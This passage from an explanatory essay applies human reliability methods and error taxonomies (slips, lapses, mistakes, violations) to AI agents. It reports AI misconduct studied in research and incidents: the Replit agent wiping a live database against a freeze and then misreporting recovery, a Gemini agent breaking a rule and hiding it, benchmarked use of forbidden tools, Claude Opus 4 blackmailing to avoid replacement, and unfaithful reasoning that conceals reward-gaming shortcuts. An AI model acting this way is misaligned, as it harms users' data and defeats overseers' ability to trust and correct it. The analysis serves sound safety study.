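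Rule-based tasks were possible candidates for automation if engineers had established and tested the rules. A computer follows a procedure more consistently than any person, but it needs accurate information about the situation to select the right one. Cummings judged knowledge-based reasoning to be beyond computers "for now", although they could help people search and organise data. She placed a fourth level, *expertise*, above it. People gain expertise by using their knowledge in widely differing conditions, so a pilot who has dealt with many system failures has more expertise than one with the same flying hours and no failures.

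Cummings also added uncertainty to the framework. In her diagram, uncertainty increases from skill to expertise, and the advantage shifts from computers to people as it rises. She explained that programmers can include only the variables they have thought of, while people can use judgement when information is missing.

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, applied the argument to machine learning. She held that these systems build a picture from pieces of data but lack *top-down reasoning*, the use of expectations to fill in what is missing. A vision system may therefore fail to recognise a stop sign half covered by leaves, which a human driver would recognise. She also described a collision between a driverless shuttle and a lorry that was slowly reversing. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up and make room, as a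 human driver would, but the shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse. Cummings thought machines would remain incapable of such reasoning for the foreseeable future.

She later extended the criticism to language models. In IEEE Spectrum's *What self-driving cars tell us about AI risks*, she argued that they could not handle missing information or assess whether their own estimates were good enough.

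### The allocation argument in 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

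This is knowledge-based work by Rasmussen's definition, because the goal was explicit and nobody had a procedure for reaching it. Alpöge guided the approach, but also said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The long proof contains many routine steps, as human mathematicians' proofs do. The claim that machines cannot do knowledge-based work is no longer tenable.

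The proof does not settle what Cummings said about uncertainty. A mathematical problem can be extremely difficult even when it is fully stated and Lean gives a definite result for every step. But an operator facing a strange reading has to act before knowing whether the meter, the valve or the pipe is at fault, and may never find out. Uncertainty and the level of reasoning can vary separately, although Cummings's diagram shows them rising together. An analyst deciding whether to use an AI operator should therefore ask how complete the information is and how quickly a mistake would show, as well as how new the problem is.

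Her more recent examples mainly concern such practical uncertainty. In an interview for Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she recalled a power cut in San Francisco the previous December, when Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for their remote operators. She strongly opposed using language models to control weapons or nuclear reactors because they can answer the same question differently each time. This concern about reliability applies to routine work as much as to new problems.

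Her criticism of language models still holds in a weaker form: a model's confidence is a poor guide to when a person should step in. On one of the two benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used, recent models were not noticeably better than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

Some skill-based tasks, at the lowest level of the framework, also remain difficult for machines. Cummings told Physics Today that her team had driven cars towards an inflatable dummy a couple of hundred times, and that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. Experienced drivers detect pedestrians with hardly any thought. Different systems drive cars and prove theorems, so the comparison doesn't describe any single model, but it shows that a task's level for people is a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

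### Looking for levels in an AI operator

Rasmussen's levels rest on an account of the human mind. In 1976 he described a fast subconscious system that handles many things in parallel, and a slow conscious one that works one step at a time and intervenes when something unexpected happens. A language model has no such division and runs the same network to produce each piece of text, whether it is copying a file name or working out why a backup failed.

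An engineer can still distinguish whether an AI operator ran fixed code, answered directly, or wrote out a long chain of reasoning before acting. These three modes look like substitutes for Rasmussen's levels, and an analyst can usually find the mode in the log instead of inferring it from the finished work.

Fixed code most closely matches a stored rule because it carries out the same instructions every time. But unlike a person, who may realise that a rule does not fit, a script checks only what it was programmed to check. A model's direct answer resembles skilled performance because it is quick and leaves no account of how the model reached it. However, a model may directly answer a question that any person would have to think through, such as what is wrong with a page of unfamiliar code.

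Extended reasoning looks most like knowledge-based work, but its length does not prove that it is. A model may write out a standard recipe step by step, which would be rule-based work in a person. The text may also omit something that influenced the answer, so Rasmussen's caution about verbal reports applies here too. An analyst can use the reasoning as evidence of how the model treated the task without assuming that it is a complete record.

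The way an agent reaches its answers may affect its errors. Sinha and colleagues found that models that answered directly made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, an effect called self-conditioning, but Qwen3 models that reasoned first did not. However, self-conditioning does not match any of Rasmussen's predictions. His skill-based errors arise when a person's attention is elsewhere, rather than from seeing earlier mistakes.

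### What replaces practice

An operator who solves the same problem every day gradually stops having to reason about it. A language model that keeps no memory between runs may reason through the problem as fully on the thousandth day as on the first. Its developer can train it further, for example on solutions it found by extended reasoning, so that it learns to give them directly. The change in how it performs the task then comes from training rather than from doing the job.

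An agent can also save its solution as a note or a script. Suppose the agent in the database example works out how to recognise old test records and writes a script to delete them. Later runs can use the script without repeating the reasoning, much as an operator follows a rule she once worked out for herself. If the company then starts storing real orders in the same format, the script will delete those too. People make a similar error when they follow a familiar routine after the situation has changed. To guard against the script's error, the company can make it check its assumptions each time, which is more dependable than asking a person to stay alert.

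The company could test whether the levels predict an agent's errors by giving it three versions of the job. One would be routine, one would contain a fault that the manual covers, and one would contain a fault that no document explains. Analysts who did not know which version they had would sort the errors by type. If overlooked details were most common in the routine version, wrong procedures in the documented one and missed side effects in the unexplained one, Rasmussen's predictions would be useful for this agent even though its mechanism is different. If the mix was the same in all three, the levels would add nothing to a plain count. The analysts should read the logs as well as the final results, because the agent may correct some kinds of error more often than others, as Allwood's students did.

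### Familiarity as a measure of difficulty

HEART relies heavily on familiarity when it sorts tasks into types. A totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences, has a nominal HEP of 0.55. A completely familiar and highly practised routine task has a nominal HEP of 0.0004, less than a thousandth as high. This order makes sense for people because practice improves their performance, and an analyst can infer something about how they are working from how practised they are.

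A task that is familiar to people may be unfamiliar to a model. A clerk may know the company's refund procedure by heart, even though it never appeared in the model's training data. The same clerk may never have seen a certain database error that programmers have discussed online thousands of times. HEART would rate the refund as the easier task, but the database error might well be easier for the model. The two rankings will often agree, because people write a great deal about the tasks they do often. In METR's data, agents also failed more often at tasks that took people longer. But how long a task takes is different from how familiar it is, so those results do not show that HEART's ranking holds for machines.

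Rating tasks by the model's familiarity with them rather than a human's would be better in principle, but the owner of an agent seldom knows what was in its training data. Even many training examples of a task would not guarantee a low error rate. HEART's task types can still help an analyst choose a varied set of jobs to test. The analyst should then use the agent's results on those jobs to rank the task types by difficulty and estimate their error probabilities.

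## Slips, lapses, mistakes and deliberate violations

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, built on Rasmussen's three levels of how people work to classify what goes wrong in his 1990 book *Human Error*. By his definition, people make an error when something they planned does not achieve what they intended, for reasons other than bad luck. *Cognitive Architecture for Modelling Human Error in Complex Dynamic Tasks* (Grant, 1997) quotes this definition.

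Swain judged error by whether an action exceeded the plant's limits, whereas Reason judged it by whether the action achieved the person's own aim. A saboteur who succeeds in wrecking a pump has exceeded the plant's limits but has made no error in Reason's sense.

### Sorting errors by intention

Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* sets out the questions an analyst should ask. If the person meant to act but the action did not go as planned, the error is a *slip* or a *lapse*. A slip is an action that departs from a sound plan, and a lapse is a failure of memory in carrying one out. If the action went as planned but the plan could not achieve its goal, the error is a *mistake*.

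Reason gives medical examples. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who does not know that the dose needs adjusting.

Slips and lapses occur at Rasmussen's skill-based level of performance. Using the wrong formula is a *rule-based mistake*, and the junior doctor's error, which came from ignorance, is a *knowledge-based mistake*.

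Rule-based mistakes take three forms. People may misapply a good rule, like a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses meningitis. They may apply a bad rule, like the technician who habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them, and whose work preceded the Clapham rail disaster. Or they may fail to apply a good rule, such as a standard procedure. Knowledge-based mistakes are more varied. Reason's list, which Grant reproduces, includes overconfidence and trouble with delayed feedback.

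An error's consequences are a poor guide to its type. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is funny, but the same kind of slip at a reactor's controls can contribute to a disaster. Reason complained that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that terrible outcomes must come from equally terrible blunders.

The scheme also explains why omissions are, as Reason reports, the most frequent type of error. To carry out an action, a person has to include it in the plan, remember it until the right moment, perform it and check that it is done. A failure at any of these stages can leave the action out.

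### Why slips take predictable forms

In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge. The bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. The driver told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. He had taken the route he normally drove in a single-decker.

Reason calls this a *strong habit intrusion*, in which a person carries out a complete, well-organised routine that belongs to some other activity. About 40% of absent-minded slips are of this kind, though the figure covers only slips that somebody noticed, and Reason acknowledges that many errors go unnoticed. The intruding routine is usually one the person has performed often and recently, in similar places and with similar movements. It is most likely to take over when a change of goal or conditions requires the person to depart from habit but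 their attention is elsewhere.

Reason explained such errors by a general principle, *under-specification*. When something needed for a correct response is missing, such as attention, knowledge or a clear view, the mind falls back on a familiar response that suits the context. In one of his examples, a children's game, a person who has just answered "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke" is asked what you call the white of an egg, and nearly always says "yolk". Another example comes from his slides for pilots, *Decision Making in the Real World*. When asked who said that the lamps were going out all over Europe, most people think of Winston Churchill, but it was Sir Edward Grey. Churchill fits the clues well enough, and people come across his name far more often.

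The second example involves two processes. *Similarity matching* brings to mind whatever resembles the cue, and *frequency gambling* picks the candidate encountered most often. The gamble is usually sensible. Suppose two faults in a plant produce the same two obvious symptoms, and the common fault is responsible 19 times out of 20. An operator who overlooks the one reading that distinguishes them, and always assumes the common fault, will be right 95% of the time. Every error will consist of mistaking the rare fault for the common one, so an analyst can predict what the error will look like without knowing when it will happen.

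### The fallible machine

In *A design for a fallible machine*, the fifth chapter of his 1990 book, Reason put these ideas into a design for an information-handling device that would be right most of the time but occasionally go wrong in the ways people do. He wanted a design that a computer could run, because a programmer has to specify every step.

The machine has a large store of knowledge and a small working memory. Each stored item has a level of activation, and when this passes a threshold, the item produces an action or sends something to working memory. Similarity matching and frequency gambling retrieve items automatically, while a slower search represents deliberate reasoning. The same processes produce right and wrong answers, so the machine has no separate source of error.

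Marsden turned part of the design into a program that answered general-knowledge questions. Grant reports that its wrong answers closely matched those people gave in experiments. This supports the account of memory, but answering such questions is very different from running a plant, and nobody had tested the program on plant work.

Cacciabue and colleagues extended the idea in COSIMO, a program that simulated nuclear plant operators. It stored each type of accident with its symptoms, the appropriate actions and how often operators encountered it. By changing a few settings, the researchers could reproduce errors seen in real crews. For example, when they made frequency count for more than similarity and required stronger evidence before the program would reconsider, the simulated operator kept its first diagnosis after the readings no longer supported it.

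Grant's main criticism was that nobody had explained what would change these settings in a real operator. The fallible machine was also too loosely specified for anyone to judge whether it could produce slips of attention. The programs therefore showed that Reason's two processes could generate some human errors, but not that they accounted for his whole list.

### Probable answers from language models

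A language model learns to predict text, so its errors may lean towards whatever is common. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words, although the decoding steps were identical.

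A 2024 follow-up by the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1 did much better, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the right answer was probable text, and it used less reasoning in those cases.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with pictures. Leading models had learned that a dog has four legs and that the Adidas logo has three stripes. When the researchers added a leg or a stripe and asked the models to count, average accuracy across seven kinds of picture was 17%. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were the correct count for the ordinary version. Other models have since overtaken those tested, but the errors follow the pattern Reason described, in which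 the wrong answer is what is usually true.

The two cases differ in an important way in when the effect appears. People get Grey's quotation wrong when they do not know the answer, whereas the coded message contains everything needed to decode it. Reason could reply that only the mental process has to be incomplete, as with the bus driver who just needed to look at his bus. A model may likewise have the information in its context without fully using it. This reading is plausible, but the experiments measured answers, so they cannot show that the two processes are alike.

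Unlike the bus driver's habits, which came from his own route, a model's habits come mostly from its training data. Its slips should therefore tend towards what is common in that data, even if it has never been common at the company using the model. If most online examples of a certain tool connect to a database called "main", an agent might type "main" at a company where that name refers to something else. The owner can look for such errors by listing where the company departs from common practice and testing the agent on those cases.

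### A written plan as an intention

Every category in Reason's scheme requires the analyst to know what the person intended, which the analyst can ask them about. An agent often writes out a plan or reasoning before it acts, and this text is the obvious place to look for its intention.

In the database example, if the plan names the test copy but the agent's command names the live database, the analyst could call this a slip. If the plan includes a backup that the agent never makes, that would be a lapse. If the plan wrongly identifies the live database as the copy and the agent carries it out, the error is a mistake. The analyst cannot substitute the user's request for the plan, because the request records the user's intention rather than the agent's. An agent that misreads the request departs from the user's intention even if it follows its own plan exactly.

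These labels describe how the text and the actions relate. They explain the error only if the text reflects what led to the action, a property researchers call *faithfulness*.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader of the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

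Faithfulness seems to depend on how much the model needs to write. METR's August 2025 report, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, found that models almost always revealed their use of a hint when it was too complicated to use without written reasoning. A written plan is therefore better evidence about a long diagnosis than about a single command.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of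 shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone judging the run by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The penalty is the likely cause, given the comparison run, but two small runs are too few to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cited the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

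Models also differ in how well they can control that writing. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at it, and that nobody knew this at release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

To test whether a plan guides the agent, an owner can change the plan and see whether the agent's actions change. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on models' reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), for example by inserting a mistake into the reasoning and checking whether the model's answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. The company could replace the database name in a saved plan with the name of another harmless copy and let the agent continue. If the agent nearly always follows the altered plan, the company can reasonably treat the plan as an intention for this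 job. If the agent still goes to the original database, a mismatch between plan and action has no particular meaning.

### Classifying errors without an intention

Erik Hollnagel proposed a scheme that avoids the problem. Borrowing terms from biology, he called the observable form of an erroneous action its *phenotype* and the underlying cause its *genotype*. An analyst can identify the phenotype just by comparing what happened with a correct plan of action. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) lists the basic phenotypes Hollnagel published in 1993. The examples below apply them to the database job.

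| Phenotype | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting too early or too late | The agent begins deleting records while the backup is still running |
| Finishing too early or too late | It stops the backup halfway |
| Omission | It never makes the backup |
| Jump forward | It deletes the records at the point where it should make the backup |
| Jump backward | It returns to an earlier step that it has already completed |
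| Repetition | It runs the deletion script twice in a row |
| Intrusion | It changes a password, which was not part of the job |

These combine into larger patterns. For example, swapping two neighbouring steps is a *reversal*, and a run of intrusions from another job is a *capture*, which is how Reason's strong habit intrusion appears in observed behaviour.

The 1993 list has no entry for performing the right action on the wrong object. An analyst would have to record a deletion in the wrong database as two errors, an omission of the correct deletion and an intrusion. Hollnagel's later method, CREAM, suits this case better because it has a separate category for actions on the wrong object.

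Errors by Boeing B-17 pilots in the Second World War show why it helps to distinguish phenotype from genotype. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. The phenotype, an action on the wrong object, was clear from the wreckage. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found the genotype when he noticed that the two switches were identical and side by side, and that pilots used them one after the other at the busiest point of the flight. He fixed a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other, and such errors virtually disappeared. Differently shaped switches would not have helped if the pilots had been using the right switch at the wrong time.

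Bolton notes that analysts have mostly used phenotypes to detect errors or generate possible ones, and Reason's categories to understand their causes. He tried to combine the two by recording where in a task a person departs from the correct procedure and which information they failed to attend to. This could work well for agents, because the log records which information was in the context at each step. But Bolton's scheme covers only slips, because he assumes that operators have the training to do the task, which an owner cannot assume of an agent.

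Phenotypes still depend on which plan the analyst treats as correct. As with an agent's event tree, the plan should contain only what the task requires, including any necessary order. For example, the backup must be made before the deletion, but the order in which files are opened may not matter.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked".

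The phenotypes are fairly clear. During a freeze, the correct sequence was to propose a change, wait for permission and then make it. The agent left out the request for permission, which is an omission, and ran a command that was not part of the sequence, which is an intrusion. The false statement about restoring the data is harder to classify, because Hollnagel's list covers the timing and order of actions but not the truth of what an operator reports.

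The genotype is much less certain, because the same command could belong to any of Reason's categories.

| Category | What would have led to the command | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The agent planned a harmless command, or one on a test database, and issued a different one | The plan written just before the command |
| Lapse | The freeze was no longer in the agent's context, or no longer influenced it | The full context at that moment |
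| Mistake | The agent took the empty results to mean that the database needed rebuilding | Its reasoning about the empty results |
| Violation | The agent recognised that the freeze applied and went ahead | Any mention of the freeze before the command |

The agent's explanation does not settle the question. It wrote that it had ignored an explicit instruction, which sounds like a violation, and that it had panicked, which sounds more like a slip. But it wrote both afterwards, in reply to an angry user. A language model can produce a confession whether or not it describes what happened, and "panicked" is what a person might say in that position. Reasoning written before the command would be better evidence, subject to the limits on faithfulness already described.

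The most useful remedy was to separate development databases from live ones, which Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced the company would do automatically. This protects live data whether the error's genotype, or underlying cause, is a slip, lapse, mistake or violation, as long as the agent cannot get round the separation. The genotype matters more for other remedies. Repeating the instruction would help with a lapse, and a clearer message about empty results would help with a mistake, but neither would do much about an agent that knew the rule and broke it.

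### Violations

A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. The action goes as planned and may achieve its goal. Unlike sabotage, a violation is usually not meant to cause harm.

Reason's slides list three kinds of violation. *Routine* violations are habitual shortcuts, such as skipping a check that everyone skips. *Optimising* violations serve a personal aim, such as making a dull job more exciting. *Situational* violations happen when following the rule seems to make the job impossible, for example because the required tool is missing. An act can be both an error and a violation, since someone may deliberately break a procedure but misjudge the danger.

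THERP covers deliberate violations such as an operator skipping a checklist to save time, and excludes only those meant to do harm. Swain and Guttmann warned that inexperienced analysts wrongly assume people will always follow instructions from a supervisor, a written procedure or plant policy, and so underestimate error probabilities.

An analyst applying the distinction to an agent needs a working definition of "deliberate" that does not depend on what, if anything, the agent experiences. A reasonable definition requires that the rule was in the agent's context, that the agent recognised in its reasoning that the rule applied, and that a permitted alternative was available. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case that meets all three conditions. An agent built from a tutorial received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, it identified the rule and the safe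 option of refusing, but it then broke the rule and reasoned about hiding this from the user. This single case does not show how often such behaviour occurs.

The definition will miss violations that do not appear in the reasoning. By the end of the Google run, it would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts.

### Rule-breaking under deadlines and targets

*PropensityBench*, a 2025 study by Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, measured how pressure affects rule-breaking. A dozen models were given tasks in simulated workplaces, where they were allowed to use some tools and told not to use others. The permitted tools kept failing while messages to the agent increased the pressure, for instance by bringing a deadline forward or warning of financial losses. On average, the models used a forbidden tool in about 47% of scenarios under pressure and 19% without it. The rates under pressure ranged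 from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for a version of Google's Gemini 2.5.

The average multiplier for pressure is therefore about 2.5. This is not comparable with HEART's multiplier of 11 for shortage of time, because HEART's figure concerns people who try to do the task properly and fail, whereas these agents chose a tool they had been told not to use. The design also made the permitted route fail, so agents that complied could not finish the job. Using the forbidden tool is therefore close to what Reason calls a situational violation.

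In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Li, Fung and colleagues tested whether agents would break constraints to meet performance targets. Each of the 40 scenarios gave an agent a multi-step task and a numerical measure of success that it could improve by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one version of each scenario, the instructions required the result, and in the other the agent had only an incentive to achieve it. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models, had the highest rate, so greater ability did not ensure that an agent kept to the rules.

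The researchers also asked the models to judge the same actions separately, and the models often recognised them as unethical. Ignorance therefore does not explain the behaviour, though the models may not have applied this knowledge when they acted. A person in the middle of a job may also miss a problem that would be obvious if someone asked about it directly.

Both benchmarks were built to provoke violations, so their percentages do not estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Newer models may also behave differently. Dragan and Popa reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. The range between models is probably the most durable result. Rates varied from about 1% to 71% in the same scenarios, so there is no sensible nominal probability for "an AI operator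 breaks a rule".

### When a test rate fails to predict violations

An error rate from repeated runs predicts future errors if the conditions stay similar. For a slip, the analyst can usually list the conditions that matter, such as similar names or a long context. A violation also depends on whether the agent has something to gain by breaking the rule, and ordinary tests may never create that incentive.

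Suppose the company's agent never breaks a rule in ordinary jobs but breaks it in 40% of jobs where the rule conflicts with a target. If 1% of jobs contain such a conflict, the overall violation rate is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. A test of 1,000 ordinary jobs would find no violations, and the usual calculation would put the rate below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. If the company then sets a strict year-end target that conflicts with the rule in every job, the rate rises to 0.4, a hundred times the earlier average. The calculation was correct for the jobs in the test, but the company applied it to jobs of a different kind.

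The violations would also occur together, because all copies of the agent would face the same target at the same time. A second copy assigned to check the first might therefore have the same reason to allow the violation.

Whether the model appears to recognise a test may matter too. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them, and where they had found compromising information about him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably a test. This does not prove that suspicion caused the restraint, because the runs may have differed in other ways, but it is good reason to doubt a low rate from tests that look like tests. The same concern does not apply to slips such as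 misreading a gauge, which a technician would not do less often because the gauge looked artificial.

Concealment lowers the probability of recovery, which is the other half of the calculation. An inspector can see a valve that a technician forgot to reopen, and the bus driver did nothing to hide the height of his bus. The Gemini 3 agent, however, broke a rule and left this out of its report to the user, so a checker who relied on that report would have found nothing wrong. The rate at which a reviewer catches an agent's slips therefore overestimates how often the reviewer will catch its violations, unless the reviewer works from records that the agent cannot edit.

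## How far the predictions rest on shared human cognition

An engineer who applies a table of human errors to a machine assumes that the table is accurate for people and that whatever makes it accurate also holds for the machine. Researchers have checked several methods against the errors people make, and the results give some idea of why the methods work as well as they do.

### Estimates against known error rates

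*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews the attempts to test these methods. Barry Kirwan ran the most informative test. He chose 30 human errors from a database of error rates, all but one of which came from observations in plants or simulators. Thirty experienced analysts then had two days to estimate the rates from descriptions of the tasks. Ten used THERP, ten HEART and ten JHEDI, another method from the British nuclear industry.

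*Estimating the impact of label design*, a study that applied HEART to medicine labels, reports that on average 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate, with individual analysts ranging from 60% to 87%. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates also correlated significantly with the true rates, so most of them could tell likely errors from unlikely ones.

A factor of ten is a generous margin. An estimate of 0.01 is within it if the true rate is between 0.001 and 0.1. If the true rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 1, someone who answered 0.01 every time would be within the margin on half of them without knowing anything about the tasks. The correlations are better evidence, because giving the same answer every time would not produce them.

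The errors Kirwan studied came from routine work, mostly maintenance, and he left out tasks that require reasoning from knowledge. The analysts still had trouble with diagnosis in THERP, errors of commission in HEART and JHEDI, and rule violations in HEART. They also judged their own accuracy poorly, and were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

An analyst can also get the overall rate right while being wrong about its causes. Bernhard Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory, where they had to stop machines for maintenance before the tools wore out. They failed at a rate of 0.029. THERP predicted 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the adjustment for conditions, and SLIM, the method based on a panel's ratings, predicted 0.037. But the SLIM judges expected the number of tasks to matter most, although pay for good performance and the amount of information mattered more. When the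 same judges ranked the 12 versions of the job by difficulty, their ranking correlated only 0.38 with the real one. The judges were not experts in human reliability, which may partly explain their errors.

### Fifteen teams and one reactor

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, examined whether analysts who study the same work reach the same answer. Fifteen teams first analysed maintenance tests at a German nuclear plant, each using its own methods. They broke the work down so differently that nobody could compare the results.

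The organisers then told all the teams which errors to analyse. Finally, they chose a single error, a failure to notice that a valve had not closed, and worked out everything except its probability. The estimates still differed considerably. Some teams had used different THERP tables, and others different rows of the same table. Boring and colleagues report that estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude even when the teams had broken the task down in the same way, although teams using THERP agreed better than those using other methods.

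The exercise had no real error rates for comparison, so it cannot show which team came closest. The organisers also did not collect uncertainty ranges, which may have overlapped for some of the answers. The exercise does show that a table of probabilities leaves much to the analyst's judgement. Kirwan's analysts, who started from descriptions of particular errors, were generally more consistent.

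### Predictions for crews in a simulator

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports on a larger test involving organisations from ten countries. Real operating crews responded to accidents in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway, and analysts predicted how they would perform. The study assessed 14 sets of predictions, including two by separate teams using SPAR-H. An earlier NRC volume lists nine actions crews had to take after a steam generator tube ruptured and four after the loss of feedwater.

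*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports less favourable findings than Kirwan's, with a spread of almost a thousandfold between predictions and experimental results. It also concludes that the quality of an analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance.

Simulators are a weak test of small probabilities because only a few crews can take part. Boring and colleagues warned about this before the results were available, and suggested also comparing the conditions that analysts expected to cause trouble with those that did. The Halden researchers made this comparison, and also ranked the actions by difficulty to see whether the predictions gave the same order.

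*Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers this study and a later one in the United States. In the US study, several teams applied each method, so the researchers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it.

### Errors in German plants

Event reports from working plants avoid the artificial conditions of a simulator, but they don't record how many opportunities there were for each error. In *Evaluation of Human Reliability on the Basis of Operational Experience*, Sträter (2000) tried to estimate error probabilities without this information. He counted how often each type of error occurred in 165 events involving human error from the databank of GRS, a German reactor safety organisation. He then used a curve to convert the counts into probabilities and compared these with 79 entries in the THERP tables.

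The correlation was 0.83. About 73% of his values fell within THERP's uncertainty ranges, and 94% agreed once he also allowed for the uncertainty in his own figures.

Sträter chose the steepness of the curve to best match THERP, which accounts for part of this agreement. His results therefore cannot confirm the general level of THERP's probabilities. But changing the steepness cannot change the order of the errors, so the correlation is some evidence that errors THERP rates as likely do occur more often. However, some errors may appear often in the reports just because operators often do the tasks in which they occur.

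Sträter had little data on hard diagnoses. Only 32 events included the times he needed to test THERP's curve for diagnosis errors, and none was a serious accident. The evidence for these methods is therefore weaker for confusing emergencies, where an error would matter most, than for routine work.

### What the critics dispute

Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, two leading critics, object to the traditional view of human error as well as to the accuracy of the numbers. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Hollnagel argues that people keep adjusting what they do to the conditions, rather than either working or failing as a pump does. The same adjustments that usually succeed sometimes end badly, and observers call an adjustment an error only when they know how it turned out. Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), treats an error as a symptom of deeper trouble in the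 system. He wants investigators to find out why the action made sense to the person at the time.

Sträter shared some of these doubts, although his own data supported THERP. He pointed out that a person's error probability, like an agent's, depends on how the analyst divides the work into units. People also change the unit as they gain experience, because they learn to take in a whole sentence or recognise a fault at a glance.

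Others complain that the methods look at individuals when teams are what fail. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites Three Mile Island, where the crew held on to a wrong diagnosis for about 138 minutes despite growing evidence against it. THERP lets the analyst choose a level of dependence between colleagues, but it doesn't explain how one person talks another out of a correct suspicion.

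The defenders reply, mainly on practical grounds, that doubtful numbers are better than leaving human error out, which Swain and Guttmann had complained about. Performance shaping factors are also an attempt to include the circumstances that the critics care about. Hollnagel himself designed CREAM to produce error probabilities, starting from working conditions. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, which takes the critics seriously, grants that the simplicity of the term "human error" can be a blessing.

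Regulators responded to the disagreement between analysts by writing guidance. *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (NRC, 2006) acknowledges the frequent criticisms that practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and that methods make different assumptions. It compares ten methods and tools with a list of good practices so that reviewers can judge whether an analyst has chosen a suitable one. For example, a method that considers only the time available is unsuitable for an analyst who wants to know why operators fail.

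The defenders have the better case for routine work. Kirwan's and Sträter's results suggest that the estimates rank errors roughly correctly, which is enough to decide what to fix first. However, the wide spread at Halden supports the critics on diagnosis during an accident. Their objections would also apply to an AI operator, since it too adjusts its actions to the conditions.

### From similar minds to similar errors

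A common reason for doubting that human error tables apply to machines is that people share a kind of mind that machines do not have. The argument has four steps:

1. People have similar limits of memory and attention.
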